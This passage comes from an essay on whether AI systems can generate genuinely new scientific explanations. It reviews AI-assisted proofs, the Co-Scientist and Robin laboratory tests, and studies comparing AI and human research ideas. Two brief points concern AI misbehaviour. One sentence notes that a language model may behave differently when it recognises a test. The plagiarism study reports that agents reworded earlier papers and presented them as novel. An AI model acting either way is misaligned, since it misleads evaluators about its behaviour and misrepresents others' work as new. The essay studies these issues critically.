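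Credit can also be hard to divide between AI and mathematicians. After AI helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) urged readers not to forget Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa, whose results had come steadily closer to a solution over several years. A solved problem is therefore not always evidence that a model produced a new concept, but a few good examples are enough to refute the claim that models can never produce one.

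### A proof and an explanation of a network

None of this shows that a model can explain why a trained network behaves as it does. The most important difference between that task and proving theorems is how answers are checked. A model can write a thousand bad proofs without doing much harm, because Lean will reject them all, and any proof Lean accepts proves the statement Lean was given.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. According to Anthropic's files, no machine compared the Lean statement of the invariant subspace result with the paper's, and the files list small differences between them. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check in which the auditors rebuilt the proof, ran it through three separate checking programs, and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert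 spaces and closed subspaces. They also removed the condition that the subspaces be closed, which makes the theorem false, and Lean rejected the altered proof.

Nothing similar exists for the claim that a "toxic persona" causes emergent misalignment. Adding or subtracting the feature gives good evidence, but every such test covers particular prompts and models, so an explanation can pass many tests and still fail the next one.

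Mathematicians had also already done much of the work of posing these problems. Sogge had stated in his conjecture exactly what a solution had to prove. When a network misbehaves, somebody must first decide what to explain and in what terms. Critics said BACON's programmers had made those decisions for it.

Finally, a correct proof may leave people without much understanding. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the local smoothing proof and two other results, calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". One of the other results disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long any algorithm must take to solve certain logic problems. 杨 reports that OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams to lead efforts to verify and explain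 the disproof.

An extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of it, found with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge released it as millions of lines of Lean code before there was a formal paper. A theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether anybody can follow the proof, but a developer who wants to know how a system will behave in a new situation needs an explanation that somebody can apply to that situation.

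The mathematical results are still relevant because explaining a network may well require new concepts that are not in the original problem but make it easier to solve. A new auxiliary equation is such an addition, a little like mass in BACON.4. The proofs show that models can introduce such concepts when a fast and reliable checker is available, but not how well they do so without one.

### Searching for ideas that researchers would miss

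A model that can produce an unusual idea may still produce familiar ones by default. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *The Alien Space of Science* by looking for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to think of.

They began with 16,068 papers about language models. A language model broke each paper into short statements of its methods, and a clustering program grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". Artiles and colleagues then trained two small models on these atoms:

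- The coherence model learned which atoms appear together in papers. It gives a high score to a combination that looks as if it could belong to one paper.
- The availability model learned which atoms belong together in a researcher's body of work. It compares a combination with the past work of 39,791 authors, takes the closest matches, and uses their median similarity as the score. Using the median prevents one unusually broad author from making an idea count as available.

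They put both scores on a common scale and ranked combinations by (1 − β) × coherence − β × availability. A higher β favours combinations further from what existing authors do. They set β to 0.7, scored all 3.35 million combinations of three atoms, and kept the top 300. Claude Opus 4.7 then turned each of these into a short research proposal.

To test the scores, they rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025 and checked how many of the combinations in 2025 papers were among its top 10,000, out of 1.14 million. With coherence alone, the list contained 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared that year, about 36 times as many as expected by chance, but 733 of those 762 had already appeared in earlier papers. Of the 1,411 combinations that had not appeared before 2025, the list contained 29, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Setting β to 0.4 raised this to 40, or 3.2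 times chance. The system therefore has some ability to anticipate new combinations, but even with this setting it missed about 97% of them.

The test would also miss the best possible "alien" ideas, because an idea that researchers published within a year can't have been very far out of their reach. Artiles and colleagues call the test an early proxy and say that stronger evidence would take years.

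They had more success making the proposals varied. When they asked Claude for 300 combinations in separate requests, the results amounted to about 57 distinct ideas, by a measure that discounts overlap. Asking for all 300 at once raised this to 198, and their own method reached 225. Much of the repetition therefore went away when Claude's earlier suggestions were in its context.

There is less evidence on quality. Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one proposal from each method. The new method and Claude tied at 4.03, random combinations got 3.75, and Google's Gemini got 3.68. With so few ratings, these differences mean little. The good score for random combinations also suggests that Claude, which wrote up the proposals for every method, can make almost any three atoms sound reasonable. The methods differed more clearly after an automated research system ran experiments on 40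 of the ideas. GPT-5.5 judged the resulting reports, ranking those from the new method highest on average and those from random combinations clearly lowest.

Running the experiments also moved some ideas back towards a familiar topic, interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside networks. Only two of Claude's ten ideas were initially about interpretability, but eight of the ten final reports were. None of the new method's ten reports shifted to interpretability in this way.

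Even so, the method does not produce explanatory hypotheses. Artiles and colleagues deliberately built the atoms from methods and left out experimental results, so the system suggests things to try but is given no surprising observation to explain. They also acknowledge that it can only recombine concepts already in the literature. A new auxiliary equation, like the one in the local smoothing proof, would not be among its atoms.

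## Co-Scientist and Robin: biomedical hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Biological explanations have to be tested by experiment, because biology has nothing like Lean to accept or reject them. Scientists have tested hypotheses from two systems built on language models, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse. Papers on both systems appeared as preprints in 2025 and in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Unlike Adam, neither system operates laboratory equipment.

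### How Co-Scientist works

A scientist starts by writing a research goal, which can be a sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The scientist can also set limits, such as considering only approved drugs. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe what happens next. Several agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 model with different instructions, repeat these steps:

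1. The Generation agent searches the web, reads papers and drafts hypotheses. Sometimes it writes out a debate between imaginary experts, and sometimes it lists assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each draft. It discards obvious failures, searches the literature for earlier versions of the idea, and checks the draft's assumptions one at a time. It also looks for old experimental findings that the hypothesis would explain better than existing accounts do. This is the part closest to abduction, but it often turns up nothing.
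3. The Ranking agent runs a tournament using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Hypotheses meet in pairs, and the model argues both sides and picks a winner.
4. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or deliberately departing from the leading ones. The originals stay in the tournament, so a revision has to beat them.
5. The Meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

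The scientist gets a ranked list at the end. For the leukaemia study below, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing what to test.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer the system ran. But the ratings come from the same model that writes the hypotheses, and it is a mediocre judge of correctness. Gottweis and colleagues found that its reviews scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 60% of the time on a dataset they built and 63% of the time on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 50% for guessing on either. In a small blind comparison on 11 goals, experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, but at 2.36 it was only slightly better than the 2.5 that four equally good systems would each average.

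The model is also poor at telling whether an idea is new unless it can search the web. When the Reflection agent reviewed already published ideas, it rated their novelty 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it.

### Drugs for leukaemia

The first laboratory test concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist looked for new uses for 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists received its 30 top-ranked candidates for this disease. They chose five, favouring drugs that act on several processes involved in relapse. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

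Binimetinib, which doctors already use for melanoma, was the most potent. A concentration of only 2 nanomolar halved cell viability in some leukaemia lines, while halving it in the non-leukaemia control line took a much higher concentration. In an earlier clinical trial, however, binimetinib did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but experiments on cell lines can't show whether that would work.

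Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence in this leukaemia, and gave the system no expert feedback along the way. Experts picked three from the resulting list. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect. The third, KIRA6, gave these results:

| Cell line | KIRA6 concentration that halves viability (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
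| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control, and suggest that the drug may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were much less sensitive than the control, so a dose that killed those cells would probably harm healthy ones first. The stem-cell idea is a reasonable hypothesis, but it came after these results, so testing it requires a new experiment.

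KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins. Other researchers had already studied IRE1α in this leukaemia, and Co-Scientist rated the idea as only moderately novel. KIRA6 killed the cells, but it may not have done so by blocking IRE1α. Mahameed and colleagues reported in 2019 that KIRA6 also strongly inhibits KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias. To test the explanation, one could remove IRE1α from the cells and see whether KIRA6 still kills them.

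The journal version also includes tests of seven drug combinations, which the 2025 preprint did not have. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs mostly strengthened each other's effects. In KG-1a cells, the drugs strengthened each other's effects in some combinations and worked against each other in others.

### Targets for liver fibrosis

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. The geneticist Gary Peltz and colleagues at Stanford asked Co-Scientist which epigenetic changes (chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence) might drive the scarring, and which drugs would act on them. Experts selected three of its top-ranked hypotheses. The team tested the drugs on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory.

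*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug reduced scarring significantly without harming the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. This test supports an explanation a little better than the leukaemia tests do, because Co-Scientist first named a cause and then a drug that acts on it. But vorinostat changes the activity of many genes, so its success is weak evidence about any one of them.

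Peltz's team credits the system with finding hidden connections in the literature, but Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well established as treatments against fibrosis and that nothing here was new. His criticism seems fair for vorinostat, which other groups had tried in models of fibrosis, though it doesn't affect whether the drug works.

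### The bacterial hypothesis

The hypothesis that received the most attention is purely an explanation of why certain stretches of DNA turn up in many different species of bacteria. These stretches, found in some bacterial chromosomes, are called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs, and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, a shell containing its DNA, and a tail that attaches to the bacterium and largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. The islands spread by making their own capsids and using parts from phages. Their presence in many species was puzzling because most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria.

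When José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London put the question to Co-Scientist, they had already found the answer by experiment but had not published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the islands interact with the tails of diverse phages, which lets the islands enter more kinds of bacteria. This matched the team's main finding. PsyPost added in its headline for *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that the problem had taken humans a decade.

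The critics base their case on what the team had already published. The team's 2023 paper in *Cell Host & Microbe*, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature*, showed that the islands make everything they need except tails, and that they occur in very different groups of bacteria. *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that Co-Scientist had received this paper as part of its input. Gottweis and colleagues say the system had "only minimal background information". The amount may have been minimal, but it included most of the answer. The comparison with a decade of human work is also misleading, because much of that work went into the findings that Co-Scientist was given.

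The 2023 paper reported that the islands take their tails from phages, and textbooks state that tails determine which species a particle can enter. The remaining step was to infer that an island able to use tails from many kinds of phage could enter many species. Nobody had published this conclusion, so Co-Scientist could not simply have retrieved it. The inference was short, though, and had much the same form as Swanson's argument about fish oil.

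According to *New Scientist*, the specialists had not drawn this conclusion immediately because they assumed that an island could only take tails from phages infecting the same cell. That would normally limit it to tails suited to the species it was already in. Their experiments later showed that the islands' capsids can leave the cell without tails and pick up tails outside, including tails from phages that infect other species. *New Scientist* suggested that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it missed the apparent obstacle. This is plausible, and it makes the case hard to score. Discoveries sometimes come from ignoring a mistaken assumption, but a system that ignores assumptions without noticing them will also produce many hypotheses that fail. The hypothesis, as Gottweis and colleagues summarise it, also leaves out where the extra tails come from, which was the surprising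 part.

Penadés accepted that the pieces were already in print, but said the system had managed to put them together. He also told the BBC that Co-Scientist's other four hypotheses all made sense, and that his group had started working on one it had never thought of. A successful test of that hypothesis would be better evidence than the original match, because nobody knew the answer when Co-Scientist proposed it.

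### How Robin works

Robin starts with only the name of a disease. Its developers chose dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye gradually die. Two of Robin's agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes of the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared the proposals in pairs and ranked one about the retinal pigment epithelium first. This layer of cells swallows the worn-out tips that light-sensing cells shed, a process called phagocytosis, but does so less well in people with the disease. Robin therefore proposed looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis. After reading about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 existing compounds and ranked them the same way.

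Human experts compared pairs of Robin's drug candidates, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used the results to write instructions for the language model that judges the tournament. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten. When shown a pair again, the judge chose the same winner 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. The judge therefore imitates expert preferences consistently, but this doesn't show that it can identify drugs that work. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which presents a different discovery system, the tournament ranks candidates by the strength of the supporting literature. This makes failures less likely, but it also favours ideas that are close to existing ones.

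### Robin's drug candidate

The researchers tested the top candidates on a standard line of retinal cells. They added a drug, waited an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Robin had suggested using fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used beads they already had. The experiment therefore measured how well the cells swallow particles in general, which may differ from how well they clear those fragments in the eye.

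The compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. It inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. Robin then recommended measuring which genes the compound switched on, and Finch found that activity of the gene *ABCA1* had tripled. Its protein pumps cholesterol and other fats out of cells. In a second round, the researchers tested ten more of Robin's suggestions, and the best was ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan use for glaucoma.

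Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold. A human scientist analysing the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. The preprint does not explain why the results differ so much. The only difference in method it mentions is that the human subtracted background light, which it describes as minimal. The comparison with Y-27632 is also uncertain, because the cells received ripasudil at five times the concentration. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

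The finding about *ABCA1* could begin to explain the benefit, since it suggests that ROCK inhibitors help cells dispose of what they swallow. But a gene can become more active as a side effect, and the researchers did not block *ABCA1* to see whether the benefit disappeared. They also say it is unclear whether the changes in gene activity are specific to this drug.

### How new was it?

Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration because of their effect on phagocytosis. The claim is narrow, since others had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the "wet" form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow, and earlier laboratory work had shown that the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 can restore phagocytosis in retinal cells. When the developers looked for the source of Robin's idea, they found one paper in its literature search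 that reported this effect in cells from human donors. As in the bacterial case, the hypothesis required combining two published findings, that the drug improves phagocytosis and that poor phagocytosis accompanies the disease.

The preprint also calls *ABCA1* a "possible novel target", which is harder to defend. Zekavat, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *An in silico model of retinal cholesterol dynamics (RCD model)*, had already included it in a mathematical model of dry macular degeneration, as a route by which cholesterol leaves these same cells. A 2021 review, *The Role of the ATP-Binding Cassette A1 (ABCA1) in Human Disease*, reports that variants of the gene affect the risk of macular degeneration. The observation that a ROCK inhibitor makes the gene more active in these cells may be new.

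The developers told The Scientist (*An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*) that the idea would have been very hard to reach without their agents, but they didn't claim a great conceptual leap. They said it was not a "move-37" moment, referring to a move in a 2016 game of Go that experts took for a mistake until it helped the program AlphaGo win. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, welcomed the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because it meant people believed the idea.

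The journal version emphasizes a different result. In a May 2026 update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues report that Robin also proposed increasing phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental compound, KL001. They know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism. It is the closest Robin came to a new explanation, but it also builds on an established link. Biologists have known since the 1970s that phagocytosis in the retina follows a daily cycle. The preprint listed KL001 among the tested compounds but did not discuss it in the main text. The journal version also adds a validation in primary human retinal cells, which should resemble cells in the eye more closely than a long-established cell line does.

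### Who chose, and what failed

Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, quoted in Clinical Laboratory International, saw in the two systems a move towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". People were also involved in nearly every step, with oncologists narrowing 30 leukaemia drugs to five and experts making the final choice in the liver work. Both the systems and the experts therefore contributed to the successes, and the published results can't separate their contributions. Penadés's question is the exception, because Co-Scientist itself ranked the matching hypothesis first, but it is only one question, and the team that asked it already knew the answer.

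Gottweis and colleagues report that two of the first five leukaemia drugs failed, as did two of the next three and one of the three types of liver drug. The record for Robin is less clear. The preprint's text gives almost no information about the candidates that did not work. It names five candidates from the first round, while Rodriques and colleagues say the team tested ten. The preprint's list of doses contains 21 compounds, which fits ten candidates in each round if one candidate was a pair of drugs.

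Even a complete list of failures would not show whether three successes out of five is impressive or ordinary, because many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish. To find out whether the tournament can predict what works, researchers would also have to test some drugs that the system ranked low and some that oncologists chose without its help. Co-Scientist also draws mainly on open-access papers and has little access to negative results, as its developers acknowledge, so it may propose ideas that have already failed in a laboratory.

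No independent laboratory seems to have published a replication of the leukaemia or ripasudil experiments by early December 2026, and neither seems to have led to a patient trial. Nature Asia notes that the leukaemia treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

Alignment researchers could do the missing comparison much more easily. An agent that proposes 30 explanations of a model's bad behaviour can often test all of them, including those it ranked last, by running code. But biologists have the advantage that, as King points out, nature does not try to deceive the experimenter, whereas a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

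## Research ideas from models and from people, compared

Nobody tested Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs against ones that oncologists had chosen without its help. A fair comparison needs many experts who work under the same rules as the model. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the first large comparison of this kind, with more than 100 researchers. The study covered natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, where people can test many ideas without expensive equipment.

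### Ideas on paper

Forty-nine NLP researchers each wrote one proposal for a new way of prompting a language model, that is, of wording or organising its instructions. They chose from seven topics, including mathematics, factual accuracy and safety. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the writers of the five best-rated ideas received another $1,000.

An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, dropped near-duplicates, expanded the rest and ranked them through pairwise comparisons. Si picked a second set from the agent's output by hand, in case the agent had ranked its best ideas too low.

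All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right only half the time. Then 79 researchers, 24 of whom had also written proposals, produced 298 reviews without knowing where each proposal came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas | Agent's top ideas | Agent's ideas, picked by hand |
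|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ideas, even when Si and colleagues averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness could be due to chance, as could the small overall lead of the agent's own top ideas.

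The human ideas were not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. So the study compared a fairly typical idea from each person with the best of several thousand from the agent. That comparison is reasonable for deciding whether to use such an agent, but it is weaker evidence of how well experts can do.

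The scores are also noisy. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were good or bad 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, reached 66% on a similar measure with finished papers. The overall scores also correlated closely with the ratings for excitement and almost not at all with those for feasibility.

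The people and the agent both proposed methods, and neither was asked for an explanatory hypothesis. The agent's literature search also excluded papers whose main contribution was analysis.

### Ideas carried out

The same team then had 43 researchers carry out the proposed research (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). Each researcher chose a topic and was randomly assigned an idea on it. The agent had produced 24 of the ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers had three months and worked for an average of 103 hours. They could adjust the details of the experiments but not the core method. Each handed in code and a short paper, and 58 reviewers judged the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

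| | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, leaving the human ideas ahead on each. None of those leads is statistically significant when each idea gets a single average score. Three become significant if every review counts as a separate data point, but that overstates the evidence because several reviews concern the same project. So the study shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but not that the human ideas were better.

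Luck could explain part of the fall. The AI ideas in this study had scored 6.00 on expected effectiveness, while all the agent's ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas had scored slightly below the human average. Scores that are high or low by luck tend to move back towards the average when new reviewers rate the same ideas, which could account for up to 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups on effectiveness. But the ideas' novelty scores had been typical of their groups, and the AI ideas still fell by a full point more than the human ideas on novelty.

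The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation: people who read a proposal tend to assume that the method will work, while people who read a finished project can see whether it did. One reviewer of a proposal wrote that an AI idea called "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". A reviewer of the finished project for another AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", complained that it did little better than prompting the model to show empathy. Once the experiments had been run, reviewers also pointed out weaknesses that hardly anyone had raised before, such as heavy computing requirements and missing comparisons with simpler methods.

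Some AI ideas also lost an attractive part when researchers carried them out. One proposed having native speakers of many languages rate a model's answers, which impressed the first reviewers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and the later reviewers counted that as a weakness. The same kind of change affected six AI ideas and no human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI ideas still fell more than those of the human ideas.

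On most measures, an idea's score as a proposal correlated only weakly with its score after someone carried it out. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals even tended to be rated less exciting after they were carried out. This matters for every study that evaluates only proposals, including most of those below. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a model from mid-2024, so the size of the drop in its ideas' scores is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

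### Ideas that somebody had already published

A reviewer can also call an idea novel because they don't know the paper it repeats. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was copied and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 that Gupta and Pruthi had generated with the code from the 2024 study, four examples published in that study, and ten from The AI Scientist, a system that writes complete papers.

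The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (a method that corresponds step by step to one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. These authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. Including the cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%.

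One of the confirmed cases is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for estimating how sure a language model is of its answer. Reviewers in the 2024 study had given it an average overall score of 6, well above the average for human ideas. Each part of its method matches a part of the method in a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, under a new name. For instance, its "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how similar the model's answers are to one another.

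The agent had a step for catching such copies, but it removed only about 1% of proposals. To see why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 real papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of the copies when given the original, but only 51% when it had to find the original with an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies submitted to it. Finding the source is the difficult part, and new terminology makes it harder.

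The 24% figure can't be compared with a human rate because the experts did not examine any human proposals. Some of those would surely have scored 4 or 5 as well, since reviewers in the 2024 study found that human ideas often made small changes to existing techniques. The instruction to assume copying may also have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier paper lowered the score by two points or more. Even so, the confirmed cases show that a high novelty score from an expert is weak evidence that an idea is new.

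### Comparing proposals with a year of papers

Instead of asking experts for their opinion, one can look at what researchers went on to do. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared their proposals with papers that appeared between January and August 2026. They call the quality they are testing research taste, by which they mean the judgement of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. (TASTE and TasteVal, two tests with similar names, concern judging proposals and choosing experiments.)

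The comparison covers four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Depending on the area, agents could search 30,000 to 95,000 older papers, and the comparison used 1,136 to 5,188 new ones. Each agent had 20 steps to search, read, draft and submit one proposal. Some agents chose their own direction, while others received a topic, an overview of the area, or a topic along with other agents' proposals. Across six language models and some larger runs, the agents produced more than 90,000 proposals.

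One score measures how much the proposals' citations overlap with the papers' citations. If a proposal and a paper each cite 20 older works and have eight in common, they cite 32 different works between them, and their overlap is 8/32, or 25%. The score combines the average overlap between each proposal and its nearest paper with the average overlap between each paper and its nearest proposal. Because the second average includes every paper, agents can't score well by writing many proposals about one small part of a field.

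The other score compares ideas. A language model summarizes every abstract in five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the proposed approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search program finds the five most similar proposals, and another language model marks which parts of the summary they share with the paper. Rarer matches count for more, so if a fraction p of the 2026 papers share a part with another similar 2026 paper, that part has weight −log₂ p.

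These figures are for machine learning systems. The last two columns are for agents with an assigned topic. The table omits the type of contribution because most papers share it, so it has almost no weight.

| Part of the summary | Papers that share it with another 2026 paper | Weight | Papers that share it with a Llama 4 Scout proposal | Papers that share it with a DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
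| Problem | 28.32% | 1.82 | 10.00% | 1.77% |
| Motivation | 42.58% | 1.23 | 20.34% | 3.01% |
| Proposed approach | 3.99% | 4.65 | 0.87% | 0.10% |
| Research plan | 7.21% | 3.79 | 0.94% | 0.04% |

ReMoE, a 2026 paper, shows how the score works. It is about language models that contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word. On a phone, only some of the experts fit in memory, and fetching the others from storage is slow. ReMoE trains the router to prefer experts it has used recently.

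An agent running on the model Qwen3.8-27B proposed TopicRoute, which does not change the router but predicts from the prompt's topic which experts the model will need and fetches them early. The judge ruled that TopicRoute shares ReMoE's problem and motivation but not its approach or plan. If no other proposal came closer, ReMoE would score (1.82 + 1.23) / 11.49, about 27%. Another Qwen agent proposed LARC, which trains only the router so that it reuses experts. LARC matches ReMoE on all four parts, so ReMoE would score 100%. A model's final score is the average over all the 2026 papers in the area.

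The judge is fairly reliable. On a sample of 40 pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 87.5% of the time about problems and approaches and 70% of the time about motivations.

### Same problem, different approach

Even research papers usually share few parts with one another. When Zhong and colleagues compared the 2026 papers with each other, the average idea score was 10% to 14%, depending on the area. They call this the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas, and no group of proposals reached half of it on either measure.

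Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the right problems but fail to turn them into the approaches that researchers go on to pursue. The DeepSeek figures fit this conclusion well. Its proposals in the area of machine learning systems matched the problem of a 2026 paper about 6% as often as other papers did, but matched the research plan less than 1% as often. The Llama 4 Scout figures fit it less well, because across the four areas the model reached very roughly a quarter to a third of the human level on every part and so was not especially bad at approaches. People also agree on approaches far less often than on problems, because an approach is more specific.

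A further test with DeepSeek, in automated research, measured which tasks and methods the proposals covered. Agents that had topics and could see one another's work missed 5.5% of researchers' activity by task and 8.9% by method, but about half of it when both had to match. They covered most of the same tasks and methods as the researchers but often combined them differently.

The proposals were also concentrated in certain kinds of research. In every area and set-up, at least 99% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were for new methods. When DeepSeek agents chose their own direction in automated research, building a benchmark made up 27% of the methods they used, compared with 7% in the human papers. In the areas of machine learning systems and world models, the language models generally proposed fewer studies than people did to measure or explain how existing systems behave. An explanation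 of emergent misalignment would be a study of this kind.

Each group had 300 proposals, far fewer than the number of human papers, so Zhong and colleagues enlarged some groups to between 3.8 and 17 times their original size to match it. As these groups grew, their scores rose slowly and only slightly, levelling off well below the human level.

One result seems to conflict with the plagiarism study. In automated research, between 0.3% and 0.5% of DeepSeek's proposals had the same approach as a similar paper from before 2026, compared with 3.4% of the human papers, though the human figure includes teams that continued their own work. But this check relies on a search program to find the earlier paper, the step at which Gupta and Pruthi's automatic checks failed, so it could also miss a copy that had been reworded.

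### Does a low match mean poor taste?

A model's idea can match the research community's and still be wrong, because researchers follow fashions and many of the 2026 papers had not been peer reviewed. Zhong and colleagues also note that a low match doesn't by itself imply low quality. In their data, Llama 4 Scout had the highest idea scores of the six models but by far the lowest ratings from human reviewers, possibly because vague proposals are easier to match. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas and the four newer ones reached 14%, so it is unlikely that the newer models were reproducing 2026 papers from their training data.

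The human level is also hard to reach for any person or model working only from the literature of 2025. Researchers who published in 2026 could read each other's work during the year and respond to the same new models. They had also run their experiments by the time they wrote their abstracts, and had presumably dropped approaches that failed. Separating taste from these advantages would require giving human researchers the same frozen literature and the same short time as the models. Until that is done, 18% measures the gap between quick proposals and finished research, and taste explains only part of that gap.

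The six models were also not the strongest of 2026. Several were small or cheap versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This matters because idea quality varies widely between systems. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between AI ideas. DeepSeek V3.2 had a rating of 1,099 on its own and 1,276 inside an agent called AI-Researcher, which means the agent's ideas would beat the model's own about 73% of the time. The other four agent designs made the same model's ideas worse. The study included no human ideas, so it can't show how close the best systems come to people.

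### Overlooked opportunities or weaker ideas?

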